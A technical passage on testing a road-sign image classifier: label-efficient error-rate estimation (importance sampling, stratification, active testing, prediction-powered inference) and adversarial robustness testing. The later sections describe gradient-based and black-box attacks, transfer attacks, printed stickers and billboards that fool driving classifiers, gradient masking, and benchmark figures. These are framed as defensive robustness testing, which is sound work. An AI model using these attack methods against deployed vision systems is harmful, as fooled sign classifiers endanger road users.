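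However, an error in a doubtful image adds only 0.07 percentage points to the estimate, while one in a confident image adds 1.5. About one sample in 17 contains a confident error, which raises the estimate from roughly 1% to 2.5%. The other samples give estimates that are slightly too low on average, and the estimator is unbiased only because the occasional large overestimate balances them.

Testers can reduce these jumps by making half of the draws completely at random. In the example, this halves the effect of a confident error to 0.75 points and lowers the standard error slightly, to 0.43. They can also make the selection probabilities more even. In theory, the best probabilities are proportional to the square root of each image's chance of being misread. The doubtful images here are 100 times as likely to be misread as the confident ones, so testers should be ten times as likely to select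 them, rather than 21 times as in the original scheme.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine unequal probabilities with strata. They allocate labels to strata in proportion to size, because Neyman allocation would require error rates that are still unknown. Within a stratum, they draw images with probabilities proportional to a score, such as the classifier's uncertainty, raised to a power between 0.25 and 1 in the results they highlight. Powers below 1 make the probabilities more even. They reweight the errors within each stratum, as the Hansen-Hurwitz estimator does, and then average the stratum estimates, weighted by stratum size. Under the square-root rule, the power would be 0.5 if the score equalled the probability of an error, but scores are seldom that accurate.

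Proportional allocation gives a stratum that makes up 1% of the pool only 1% of the labels, whereas selection by scores alone might give most of the labels to the snowy images. The combined method therefore improves on sampling with unequal probabilities alone only if the strata remove more variance than this restriction adds.

### Making the sample resemble the pool

All these uses of confidence depend on how well the classifier suits the images it is given. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* gives the example of a hospital that wants to use a scan classifier trained abroad on other patients and equipment. Stratifying by confidence worked very well when the network suited the new images but much less well when it didn't, which is the case the hospital needs to detect.

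*Cross-entropy sampling*, which the paper introduces, uses the outputs of the neurons in the last hidden layer instead. These tend to be more stable than the final prediction when conditions change. The method builds a sample whose neuron outputs are distributed like those of the whole pool:

1. Record the last layer's outputs for every image in the pool, and divide each neuron's range into equal sections.
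2. Start with a small random sample.
3. Add images that make the sample's distribution over the sections as similar as possible to the pool's.
4. When the sample reaches n images, have people label them and report the share of errors.

*Cross-entropy* measures the similarity in step 3. If a share P(s) of the pool and a share Q(s) of the sample fall in section s, the cross-entropy is −Σ P(s) ln Q(s), which is smallest when the shares match. Suppose 80% of the pool falls in a neuron's lower section and 20% in the upper one. A sample split 80–20 scores 0.500, one split 90–10 scores 0.545, and one split 50–50 scores 0.693. The method averages these scores over all neurons.

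According to the paper, this takes about half as many labels as random sampling for the same precision. The estimator has no correcting weights, so it relies on the sample resembling the pool in whatever causes errors. A sample could match the pool on each neuron separately but still have different combinations of neuron values.

### Using each label to choose the next

The methods described so far can choose all the images, or at least set each image's selection probability, before people start labelling. Adaptive methods use the results as they come in to choose which images to label next.

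*Gradient-based sampling* adapts the stratified approach. After each label, it draws the next image from the stratum where one more label would most reduce the estimated variance. This avoids guessing the error rates in advance, but it could repeat the mistake in the last row of the allocation table. If the first few clear-light images contain no errors, the estimated variance there is zero, and the method draws no more images from that stratum. Requiring a minimum number of labels per stratum prevents this.

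*DeepEST* is designed to find many errors while still estimating λ. It chooses the first image at random. Each later image comes either from a random draw or, with probability r, from a draw that favours images linked to those already in the sample. The links depend on the auxiliary variable, and an image whose value is below a threshold has none. An image's selection probability at a given step is

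q = r × (its share of the total link weight) + (1 − r) / (number of images left)

The estimate at that step is the number of errors already found, plus z / q for the new image, all divided by N. The final estimate is the average over all steps.

Suppose r is 0.8, the pool has 10,000 images, and people have labelled 50 of them and found six errors. An unlinked image then has a selection probability of 0.2 / 9,950. If that image is selected and the classifier got it wrong, the estimate from that step is 49,756 errors, which is more than the number of images in the pool. When the estimates from 200 steps are averaged, that one error adds about 2.5 percentage points to the final error probability. As with the Hansen-Hurwitz estimator, errors in images that looked safe cause large jumps in the estimate.

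Nguyen and colleagues proposed a form of *active testing* in 2018, and Kossen and colleagues extended the approach in 2021 with a second model, called the surrogate, that predicts where the classifier is likely to be wrong. Testers train the surrogate on the original training data and the test labels collected so far. They select the next image with a probability based on its predictions, and retrain it as more labels arrive. If q is the probability with which they selected the m-th image from those remaining, the result for that image gets the weight

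v = 1 + (N − n) / (N − m) × (1 / ((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

The estimator is the sum of the weighted errors divided by n. With random selection, q is 1 / (N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. In a pool of 10,000 with a budget of 200, an image selected halfway through the budget has a weight of about 0.11 if it was ten times as likely to be selected as under random sampling, and about 9.9 if it was a tenth as likely. The estimate is unbiased as long as every remaining image has some chance of selection, even if the surrogate is poor. However, a poor surrogate can make the estimate very variable. Zhu, Wu and Xu (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators*, also point out that retraining the surrogate can take a lot of computation.

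### Correcting machine labels with human ones

Testers can also have a vision-language model label the entire pool and use a smaller number of human labels to correct its mistakes. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 as *prediction-powered inference*. Let f be 1 if the model's label differs from the classifier's answer and 0 otherwise, and let z be 1 if people find that the classifier was wrong. The estimator is

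λ̂ = (average of f over the pool) + (average of z − f over the human-labelled images)

Suppose the model disagrees with the classifier on 3% of the pool. People then label 1,000 images drawn at random from the pool. They find that the classifier got 10 wrong, whereas the model had disagreed with it on 31. The estimated error probability is 3% + (10 − 31) / 1,000, or 0.9%. The second term corrects for the model's mistakes, which makes the estimate unbiased however bad the model's labels are.

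The precision depends on how often z and f differ. For the early sign classifier with λ = 1.03%, suppose the model flags 80% of the true errors. If it also flags 0.2% of the correct answers, the standard error with 1,000 human labels and a very large pool is 0.20 points, the same as for Neyman allocation. If it flags 2% of the correct answers, the standard error is 0.46 points, and the testers would get a smaller one by ignoring the model. They can fix this by multiplying f by a coefficient in both parts of the formula. The best coefficient here is about 0.29, which lowers the standard error to 0.28 points.

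Volkov and colleagues found a 4.7% error rate on ImageNet even where two such models agreed. The version without a coefficient would therefore probably do more harm than good, unless road signs are much easier to label.

### Experiments comparing the schemes

The largest direct comparison is *DeepSample*, by Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024). They tested eight techniques, five of them new, on nine networks that classified images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and on two networks that predicted steering angles. They used label budgets of 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 and repeated each experiment 30 times, for a total of 33,000 runs. Most techniques used one of three auxiliary variables, which for the classifiers were confidence and two versions of surprise.

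Two of the new techniques, stratified and gradient-based sampling, divide the images into ten strata, each containing images with similar auxiliary values. Since the true error rates are unknown, stratified sampling allocates labels according to how much the auxiliary variable varies within each stratum. Unequal probability sampling uses the Hansen-Hurwitz scheme. The grouped version randomly splits the pool into n groups and draws one image from each, so it never selects the same image twice. The two-stage version draws a stratum with probability proportional to its total auxiliary value, then draws a random image from that stratum.

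With 200 labels and confidence as the auxiliary variable, the techniques found these average numbers of errors:

| Technique | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 14.6 | 57.3 | 78.0 |
| Cross-entropy | 15.6 | 55.8 | 70.4 |
| Gradient-based | 28.2 | 68.4 | 86.2 |
| Stratified | 38.4 | 78.7 | 109.2 |
| Two-stage unequal | 69.5 | 108.9 | 141.5 |
| Unequal probability | 69.8 | 106.9 | 143.6 |
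| Grouped unequal | 70.6 | 106.0 | 142.3 |
| DeepEST | 80.5 | 108.7 | 136.4 |

The techniques ranked differently for estimating accuracy. Guerriero and colleagues made 24 comparisons, varying the task, budget, accuracy of the network and auxiliary variable. Stratified sampling was among the best three techniques in 22 of them, gradient-based and simple random sampling in 12 each, and unequal probability sampling in 11. DeepEST was never among the best three. They report that cross-entropy sampling never was either, but their ranking for the steering networks puts it first by root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared difference between estimate and truth).

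The differences were mostly small, but DeepEST and the two-stage method gave worse estimates than the other methods, which Guerriero and colleagues consider equally effective overall. The two-stage method's errors came largely from outliers, caused by images that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. The typical error was larger with 800 labels than with 50 in five cases: three with the two-stage method, one with cross-entropy sampling, one with unequal probability sampling, and none with simple random sampling.

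Unequal probability sampling and its grouped version were the best compromises for testers who want both a good estimate and many errors to study. Confidence was the best auxiliary variable for finding errors, while the distance-based version of surprise most often gave the best estimates. Confidence is also easier to obtain, because the classifier already produces it.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro report much larger gains over random sampling. They divide random sampling's mean squared error by that of each other method, so a value of 9 means random sampling would need about nine times as many labels to match that method's error.

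| Dataset | Classifier's error rate | Labels | Stratified | Unequal probability | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.83% | 200 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.66 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.83% | 750 | 1.21 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| Proprietary table data | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Proprietary table data | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |

The error rates probably explain much of the difference between the two studies. When a classifier is wrong on one image in five, a random sample already contains many errors, so sampling with unequal probabilities gains little. The MNIST networks in *DeepSample* were wrong on 5% to 10% of images, compared with 1% in the other study. Testers trying to support a claim of one error in 1,000 therefore have more reason to use unequal probabilities than the *DeepSample* rankings suggest, provided that the classifier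 is rarely wrong when it is confident.

The combined method isn't always best. In the CIFAR-10 test with 750 labels and the larger test on proprietary data, it performed too similarly to unequal probabilities alone to tell which was better. With 80 labels on a dataset of digits, unequal probabilities alone did clearly better, at 3.44 compared with 2.20. With 50 labels on a breast cancer dataset, a badly aligned score made unequal probabilities slightly worse than random sampling (0.92), and adding strata raised the value to 1.65. An adaptive method did best on MNIST, with 10.31 for 100 labels and 12.82 for 1,400. All these figures depend on the score, power and strata, which testers have to choose before they have any labels.

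### Judging an estimator by its bias

Zhu and colleagues argue that researchers often judge such methods by the wrong measure. They compared random sampling with another form of active testing, by Ji and colleagues, on ten datasets of images, texts and exam questions. They repeated each comparison 100 times and looked at the results for 20, 60 and 80 labels.

Ji's method groups the images by predicted label and confidence, and starts with a prior estimate of each group's accuracy, based on the classifier's confidence. It then repeatedly chooses an image to label from the group where one more label should reduce the uncertainty most. The prior estimates can bias the result. For example, suppose the prior estimate for one group is 99% and carries as much weight as ten labelled images. If the classifier gets eight out of ten newly labelled images right, the combined estimate is (9.9 + 8) / 20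 = 89.5%, although the labels alone suggest 80%.

On ImageNet with 60 labels, active testing had a root mean squared error of 0.042, compared with 0.049 for random sampling. With 80 labels, active testing stayed at 0.042 while random sampling improved to 0.046. Given the classifier's accuracy of 78.7%, random sampling should reach an error of 0.042 at about 95 labels. Active testing's error hardly fell because most of it was bias, which more labels from the same procedure may reduce only slowly.

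The other common measure is a significance test of whether the average estimate differs from the truth. It has the opposite weakness, because it may reject a very precise estimator for a negligible bias. The two measures favoured different methods in 22 of the 30 comparisons. Zhu and colleagues therefore propose a test with a tolerance, ε. With s as the standard deviation of the estimates over R repetitions, and t as a constant from a standard statistical table, an estimator passes if

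|bias| + t × s / √R < ε

They also offer an algorithm to choose the tolerance ε. It sets ε to a margin δ plus t × s / √R, and looks for the smallest δ at which one method passes and the other fails. But t × s / √R then appears on both sides of the test and cancels, leaving |bias| < δ. The test therefore ignores the variability of the estimates, and the margin depends on which two methods are being compared. It makes more sense to choose ε based on the needs of the application.

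Any such evaluation also requires labels for the whole dataset, so that researchers know the true error probability, and sign testers therefore can't run it on their own pool. They will have a single estimate, and a small bias may matter less to them than a large standard error. But they should be able to show why their estimator is unbiased, or how large its bias could be, before they rely on it for a strict claim.

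### Searching for errors is a different task

Developers need examples of a classifier's mistakes to improve it, but the best sample for that purpose is nearly useless for estimating λ if they simply count the errors. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives and Distribution* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the two goals differ by comparing 15 ways of selecting 50 to 200 inputs. The comparison included 22 settings in which networks classified digits, film reviews or Android apps. In many settings, half of the inputs came from a changed distribution, such as corrupted or adversarial images.

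Selecting the inputs with the greatest distance-based surprise found the most errors, an average of 105 per 125 inputs. Accuracy on those inputs differed from the network's true accuracy by an average of 73 percentage points. Random sampling had the smallest difference of any method, 1.97 points. Two methods that select for variety came close, at 2.16 and 2.19 points, so selecting for variety distorts the accuracy estimate much less than selecting for uncertainty.

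Zhang and colleagues report a difference of 22.68 points for DeepEST, but they apparently calculated accuracy directly from the selected inputs, without DeepEST's correcting weights. Their result therefore shows the effect of leaving out the weights rather than how well DeepEST estimates accuracy when used as intended. In one MNIST setting, the network's true error rate was 5.1%, and DeepEST found an average of 38 errors per 125 images. Without the weights, the estimated error rate would be 30%, about 25 points too high, which is close to the difference they report.

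The rankings changed little between types of distribution shift. Random sampling still works under a shift because it draws directly from the changed pool. It doesn't help if that pool doesn't represent future use.

Some searches look for *confident errors*, which are dangerous because nothing signals that the classifier may be wrong. Selecting images by low confidence would miss them. The coverage-based search that Bansal and Weld proposed in 2018 assumes that confident errors tend to occur near one another. Each error found "covers" the confident images that resemble it, with closer images counting for more. The search then selects the image expected to add the most new coverage, given its estimated chance of being an error and the number of images near it. This stops the search from repeatedly finding the same mistake. If the classifier confidently mislabels twenty photographs of one faded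 stop sign, the first provides most of the coverage, so the search moves on to other images.

Bennette, Maurer and Sisti proposed a search based on *adversarial distance*, the size of the smallest alteration to an image that changes the classifier's answer. The search first sends people the images for which this distance conflicts with the classifier's confidence, such as a sign that the classifier identifies with 99% confidence but would classify differently after a tiny alteration. People label the original photographs, and the altered versions serve only to measure the distance.

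Interpreting a count of confident errors requires knowing how many to expect. If a classifier labels 200 images with an average confidence of 98%, and the confidence figures are accurate, it should misclassify about four of them. Four errors would not indicate a special weakness, but 12 would suggest that the classifier is overconfident about images of this kind.

The raw error count from either search doesn't give a usable estimate of λ. If people label 200 images from a search and find 30 errors, the error rate in that sample is 15%, but the sample is biased because the search chose images that looked suspicious. Weighting can't correct this bias when the search always picks the top-ranked image, because each image then has a selection probability of either one or zero, and the labels contain no information about the images with probability zero. Testers could instead use coverage or adversarial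 distance as an auxiliary variable, give every image at least a small chance of selection, and apply the Hansen-Hurwitz estimator.

Testers can also treat the searched images as a separate stratum. Suppose people label 500 images from a search of a 100,000-image pool and find 60 errors. The testers then draw 1,000 random images from the other 99,500, and people find nine errors, so they estimate about 896 errors in that part of the pool. Adding the 60 known errors gives an estimated total of 956, or about 0.96% of the pool. The search has to end before the testers draw the random sample. If developers retrain the classifier on the 60 errors, the estimate applies only to the old version, and the testers need a fresh sample for the new one.

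## Testing every cell for adversarial examples

So far, testers have chosen images to label from existing photographs. These include almost no adversarial examples, because someone has to construct them, so finding them takes a different kind of search. Gariel and colleagues designed their certification framework for large differences between images, such as weather and distance, and mention sets of perturbed images only as a possible addition. A *perturbation* is a change to an image that should not alter its correct label.

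### Why a cell that passes can still contain errors

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by their resistance to attack, includes for comparison one ordinary network, which labels 94.78% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. If an attack can change each colour value by up to 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, the network's accuracy drops to 0.0%. So for practically every photograph that the network gets right, there is a nearly identical image that it gets wrong. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) therefore warns that accuracy on a test set may not be enough to judge a classifier.

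These neighbours belong to the same cell as the original photograph. A change of 8 units is far smaller than the distance that Yang and colleagues measured between CIFAR-10 classes. The correct label stays the same over such a small distance but the classifier's answer changes, so the homogeneity assumption fails even in cells small enough for all their images to share one label. If 29 photographs of stop signs in rain at dusk all pass, each may still have a misclassified neighbour, and testing more photographs of the same kind wouldn't reveal this.

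Adding random noise to the photographs is unlikely to reveal an adversarial example. Suppose the classifier's score for "stop sign" is 5 higher than the next-highest score, and changing any one colour value by one unit moves this lead by 0.001. A sign image has 12,288 colour values. If each changes by two units in the direction that reduces the lead, the lead falls by 12,288 × 2 × 0.001 ≈ 24.6 and the label changes. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel out, and the lead typically moves by only √12,288 × 2 × 0.001 ≈ 0.22. Real networks are less regular than this, but the calculation shows how errors can be close to every image and still almost never turn up by chance.

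### Obligations that include perturbations

Testers can extend coverage to adversarial examples by making each test obligation a combination of a cell, a family of perturbations and a strength. For the sign classifier, four types of sign (stop, no entry, speed limit, any other) in three conditions (clear light; rain or dusk; snow, glare or partial occlusion) give 12 cells. The families and strengths might be:

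| Family | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pixel changes (largest change to any colour value) | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Physical stickers or patches (share of the sign covered) | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Rotation and shift | 3° and 1 pixel | 6° and 2 pixels | 12° and 4 pixels |
| Weather and blur (share of the amount that people tolerate) | A third | Two thirds | All |

With 12 cells, four families and three strengths, there are 144 obligations.

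Test results also depend on how testers measure a perturbation. The first row limits the largest change to any single value, but testers could limit the total change, which allows large changes to a few pixels. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness tests, attacks each network under three such measures, on the grounds that testing under only one can miss a network's worst failures.

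Every search needs a starting image, or *seed*. Testers might draw 30 labelled photographs at random from those in each cell that the classifier gets right, since the others are already ordinary errors. That makes 360 seeds. Each seed needs 12 searches, one for each combination of family and strength, for a total of 4,320. The computer does most of this work, because each perturbed image keeps its seed's label until a person checks it.

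An obligation that testers have dealt with can have one of three results:

- *Searched*: the search found no error from any of the 30 seeds.
- *Searched and error found*: at least one seed has a perturbed version that the classifier mislabels and a person still labels correctly.
- *Proved free of errors*: a mathematical proof shows that no permitted perturbation of any of the 30 seeds changes the classifier's answer.

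Even a proof covers only the images around the 30 seeds, not the whole cell. If 30 random seeds produce no error, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that at most 9.5% of the cell's other correctly classified photographs have a misclassified neighbour.

Each strength is an upper limit, so an error found at the mild strength also counts at the medium and strong ones, and a proof for the strong limit covers the milder ones. A search that finds no error at the strong limit is weaker evidence about mild perturbations, because it may have mostly tried larger changes.

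A single coverage percentage doesn't show the difference between these results. In the table below, the testers have searched or proved every obligation for three classifiers.

| Result | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved free of errors | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Searched, no error found | 120 | 40 | 140 |
| Searched, error found | 12 | 104 | 4 |
| Obligations covered | 100% | 100% | 100% |

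Coverage is 100% for A, B and C, although testers found errors in 12 obligations for A and 104 for B. The share of obligations without a known error is 92% for A, 28% for B and 97% for C, but this share can also mislead, because C could be the same classifier as B, tested with a weaker search. Testers should report all the counts, separately for each family and strength, and describe the search they used.

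### Searching with access to the network

Testers who have the network's weights can calculate which changes to an image do the most damage. They start from a *loss*, a number that is higher the worse the classifier's output fits the correct label. The *gradient* of the loss shows, for each colour value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, write one step of the search as

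x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇L) )

where x⁽ᵗ⁾ is the image after t steps, ∇L is the gradient and α is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction for each colour value, so every value moves by α. The operation Π then moves any value that has gone too far back to the permitted limit. With a limit of 8 and steps of 2, a colour value that starts at 120 and always moves upwards goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128, and then stays at 128.

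The search succeeds as soon as the classifier's label changes. If it fails, testers can take more steps or restart from a random point within the limits. In *Auto-ART*'s experiments, a search takes 100 steps.

Finding an adversarial example in a cell proves that the classifier makes an error there, once a person has confirmed the label, but a search that finds none does not rule out errors that another search might find. Fisher and colleagues likewise say that software testing in general can never show that bad behaviour is absent.

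Searching over rotations and shifts requires no gradient, because a computer can try nearly all the possibilities. Angles from −12° to 12° in steps of one degree, combined with shifts of up to four pixels in each direction, give 25 × 9 × 9 = 2,025 versions of each seed. For 360 seeds, that is 729,000 classifications. The classifier could still make errors between the grid points, at 3.5° for example, but a finer grid can reduce this risk.

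For weather, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) uses learned models of natural variation, such as one that can turn a clear photograph into a snowy one. Testers could search over such a model's settings, but people would need to check that the result looks like real snow.

### Searching without access to the network

A car maker that buys the classifier from a supplier may see only its labels and confidence. It can still search for adversarial examples by trial and error, for example by changing the colours in a randomly placed square and keeping the change if confidence in the correct label falls. This usually takes many more attempts than following the gradient, but it works even when the gradient is misleading.

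Testers can also attack a different network whose weights they have and try the resulting images on the supplier's classifier. This often works because networks trained for the same task tend to share weaknesses.

The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) describes a more selective method, a *tree search* that identifies the elements of an image to which a self-driving system is most vulnerable. Each branch represents a choice of which element to alter, and the search makes more attempts on branches that have already brought it closer to an error.

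The same survey describes DeepBillboard, a method for designing roadside billboards that can trigger steering errors in an autonomous car. Such a billboard has to work across a series of images as the car approaches, and so does a sticker on a sign. Testers should therefore search for sticker designs that each fool the classifier from several distances and angles, then print the most successful ones and photograph them on real signs.

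### Proving that a small region is free of errors

Formal verification calculates which outputs the network can produce over a whole region of images, instead of testing the images one at a time. A simple method tracks the lowest and highest possible values through each layer.

A tiny example network has two inputs, both 0.5 in the seed. Neuron A subtracts the second input from the first and replaces a negative result with zero. Neuron B adds the two inputs. The correct label's score minus the other label's score is B − 2A, so the classifier is right whenever this is positive.

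If each input can change by 0.1, it lies between 0.4 and 0.6. A is then between 0 and 0.2, and B is between 0.8 and 1.2. The lead is at least 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, which proves that no permitted change causes an error.

If each input can change by 0.2, A can be as high as 0.4 and B as low as 0.6. The calculation now gives a lower limit of 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = −0.2, so the proof fails, but there is no error in this region either. A reaches 0.4 only when the inputs are 0.7 and 0.3, and B is then 1.0, which leaves a lead of 0.2. The limit is too low because the calculation combines two extremes that can't occur together. A failed proof therefore doesn't show that the classifier makes an error, and testers have to record the obligation as searched, or search it if they haven't yet.

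More precise methods avoid some of this pessimism but take longer. In 2020, Fisher and colleagues wrote that exhaustive verification was not possible for systems of realistic industrial size, except for a small class with special characteristics. They also noted that a proof is only as good as the requirement it starts from. For example, a proof against small pixel changes does not cover stickers. Robey's work includes proofs against more realistic changes, with experiments on the small images in MNIST and CIFAR-10.

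One five-layer network on RobustBench was trained specifically to make verification easier. At a limit of 8 units, it labels 32.64% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly under attack, and proofs guarantee the correct label for 32.24%. Attacks and proofs together therefore settle all but 0.40% of the images, or 40 out of 10,000. The drawback is that the network labels only 44.73% of the unaltered images correctly, which is too few for use in a car.

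### How a weak search creates false assurance

Some classifiers look robust because their gradients are useless for finding adversarial examples. Suppose a supplier rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before passing it to the network. A small change to a value then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and gives the search no direction. The classifier may still have as many errors nearby as before, but a search that relies on the gradient will find none. Testers can avoid this problem by ignoring the rounding when they calculate the gradient, or by using a search that needs no gradient.

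RobustBench tests its entries with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, some with access to the network and some without. The set is much stronger than a single gradient search. Four networks on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard come from papers that propose ways to make classifiers robust, yet under AutoAttack all four classify less than 1.4% of the images correctly.

Even AutoAttack can miss errors. The leaderboard also records the lowest figure that any known attack has achieved, and for some networks it is clearly lower:

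| Network | Correct after AutoAttack | Correct after the best known attack | What the stronger attack did |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% | Replaced a component that obstructs the gradient with an approximation |
| Stable Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | Added images that fool the network it was based on |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% | Restarted a search without gradients 30 times |

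MeanSparse would top the leaderboard on its AutoAttack result, but it ranks second under the stronger attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still calls it the most robust model, citing 75.28%.

An *adaptive* attack is one that somebody designs for a particular classifier after studying how it works. RobustBench describes such attacks as valuable but too time-consuming and too hard to standardise for a leaderboard, so it instead restricts which kinds of network can enter. People testing a sign classifier have only that one to examine, so they can take the time to design an attack for it.

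Testers can also check the search itself. An ordinary network trained on road signs, with no protection against attacks, makes a good control. If the search finds few errors in it at the strong limit, the search is probably too weak. Doubling the number of steps should make little difference to the result. The search may also be at fault if attacks without access to the network's weights succeed more often than attacks with access, because knowing the weights should help. *Auto-ART* compares the two kinds of attack before its main tests.

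### Robust accuracy in 2026

*Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly both without an attack and under attack. A better attack can only lower the measured value, so any published figure is an upper limit on the true value.

As of April 2026, the best network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, which dates from 2024, had an ordinary accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71% at a limit of 8 units. Robust accuracy has improved since 2018, when an influential network reached 44.04%, but the best network still misclassifies more than a quarter of the images under attack. RobustBench's leading network for CIFAR-100 has an ordinary accuracy of about 75% and a robust accuracy of about 43%.

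Bunzel averaged the results for all the networks on the leaderboard trained to resist attacks. Where he could find a network of exactly the same design without this training, he also compared the ordinary accuracy of the two.

| Images | Limit | Networks | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 14.0 points |
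| ImageNet | 4 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.5 points |

(The averages use the AutoAttack results, so they are slightly too high for the networks that stronger attacks have exposed. The exact matches cover 41 networks for CIFAR-10, ten for CIFAR-100 and all 30 for ImageNet.)

The last column matters for the sign classifier, because lower ordinary accuracy means a higher λ. Road signs are easier to classify than these benchmarks, so the loss of accuracy would probably be smaller. But with a limit of one error in 1,000, even a loss of 0.1 percentage points would use up the allowance. Developers may therefore have to choose between a classifier that meets the claim about λ and one that resists attacks better.

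The benchmark results also suggest what the 144 obligations would look like in practice. For the best CIFAR-10 network, attacks succeed on (93.68 − 73.71) / 93.68, or about 21%, of the images that it normally gets right. If the same were true of road signs, the chance that all 30 seeds in a cell withstand the attack would be 0.79³⁰, or less than one in 1,000. Nearly every cell would end up as "error found" for strong pixel changes. Testers should therefore also record how many seeds the search succeeded on and the smallest perturbation that caused an error. A cell where one seed in 30 fails at a limit of 8 is very different from one where all 30 fail at a limit of 2. (How common errors are among random perturbations of a seed is a separate measurement.)

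### How much perturbation is too much

If a perturbation changes what a person sees, the classifier may be right to change its answer. The permitted amount of change depends on the perturbation family and sometimes on the traffic sign. A rotation of 12° leaves a stop sign readable, but a clockwise quarter turn makes a straight-ahead arrow point right. A sticker that covers 10% of a speed-limit sign may hide a whole digit, depending on where it is placed.

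Testers can set the limits with an experiment before the search begins. If they waited until they had seen the results, they might be tempted to exclude the perturbations that the classifier handles badly. In the experiment, they show labellers a mixture of original and perturbed photographs, without saying which are which, and ask them to identify each sign. No labeller should see two versions of the same photograph, since the clearer one would give away the answer. Suppose people read 98% of the originals correctly, 97% of those with medium blur and 85% of those with strong blur. The strong blur then makes the signs too hard to read, and the testers should reduce it. Hu and colleagues took the same approach with pictures of cars.

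The limits hold only on average, so people also have to check the errors the search finds, again without seeing the intended label. If people misread an image too, it doesn't count as an error. This check matters most for weather, blur and stickers.

The check needs little labelling because one confirmed image is enough to mark an obligation as "error found". For classifier B, people might have to look at only 104 images, or somewhat more if some of the first candidates are unreadable. Counting how many seeds fail takes more work, since people have to confirm an error for each one.

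### Hard photographs that nobody altered

Some ordinary photographs also fool classifiers consistently. Hendrycks and colleagues call them *natural adversarial examples* and collected two sets. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 images from 200 of ImageNet's classes. ImageNet-O contains 2,000 images that belong to none of the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes.

Researchers built ImageNet-A by downloading images that their owners or other users had already labelled, then removing every image that a ResNet-50 network classified correctly. They also removed images where the network gave the correct class a confidence above 15%, and kept at most 15 images for each type of confusion, such as Persian cat for lynx. People then chose images that were clear and showed only one class. For dragonflies, a basic filter reduced 81,413 images to 8,925, selection using the network left 1,452, and people chose 80 of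 those.

ImageNet-O contains only images that the network confidently assigned to a class it was trained on, even though none of those classes was correct. It tests whether a classifier's confidence is low for unfamiliar kinds of images.

Hendrycks and colleagues selected the ImageNet-A images to fool ResNet-50, but other networks failed on them too. DenseNet-121 got about 2% right, while typical networks get over 90% right on ordinary images of the same classes. One network classified a candle as a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94% confidence, with no pumpkin in the picture. On ImageNet-O, the networks' confidence was hardly better than chance at separating unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

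These results are for networks from 2019. In 2021, OpenAI reported that its vision-language model CLIP classified 77% of ImageNet-A correctly. Images that fooled one generation of networks are therefore a poor test for the next, so people validating a sign classifier should use that classifier to find hard photographs.

Resistance to pixel changes doesn't protect a classifier against such photographs. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a network on gradient-based adversarial examples, its accuracy on ImageNet-A rose only from 1.31% to 2.69%, while its accuracy on ordinary images of the same classes fell from 89.22% to 81.88%. Hard photographs therefore need their own family. They have no seed or strength, so they add one obligation per cell, bringing the total to 156.

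For road signs, testers could take provisional labels from a map that records where each sign stands. They would remove the photographs where the classifier agrees with the map, and people would check the rest. Some disagreements will come from an outdated map, and others from signs that nobody could read. Testers could also build a counterpart to ImageNet-O by collecting images of shop logos, advertisements and other objects that resemble signs, then checking whether the classifier confidently labels them as traffic signs.

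### Whether worst-case pixel changes matter

Many uses of a classifier involve no attacker. Rain and dirt alter images by chance, and the calculation at the start showed how unlikely chance is to produce the worst possible combination of 12,288 colour values. A classifier that sorts holiday photographs may never make errors of this kind. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite Gilmer and colleagues (2018), who object that pixel changes are unrealistic even for attackers. An attacker can often submit any image, and could simply copy a photograph that the classifier is known to get wrong.

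The low probability of an adversarial example does not protect a classifier once somebody is trying to produce one. The operational profile describes what cameras normally record, but an attacker looks for images that the classifier gets wrong and puts them in front of the camera. A sticker that makes the classifier label a stop sign as "speed limit 50" affects every passing car that uses that classifier. An estimate of λ from last year's recordings would not include any of these errors.

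This reply is stronger for some families than for others. Anyone with a printer can put a sticker on a sign, but changing individual pixel values requires access to the data between the camera and the classifier, and an attacker with that access could probably do more harm to the car in other ways. For the sign classifier, stickers and natural hard photographs should therefore carry more weight in a safety decision than small pixel changes. For a website that accepts uploaded images, pixel changes are a realistic attack because the attacker controls the whole file.

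RobustBench defends research on pixel changes partly because it can also help against types of perturbation that a network wasn't trained on. The results on ImageNet-A suggest that this benefit is limited, so testers shouldn't assume that a good result for pixel changes carries over to stickers or snow.

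## Estimating how often small changes cause errors

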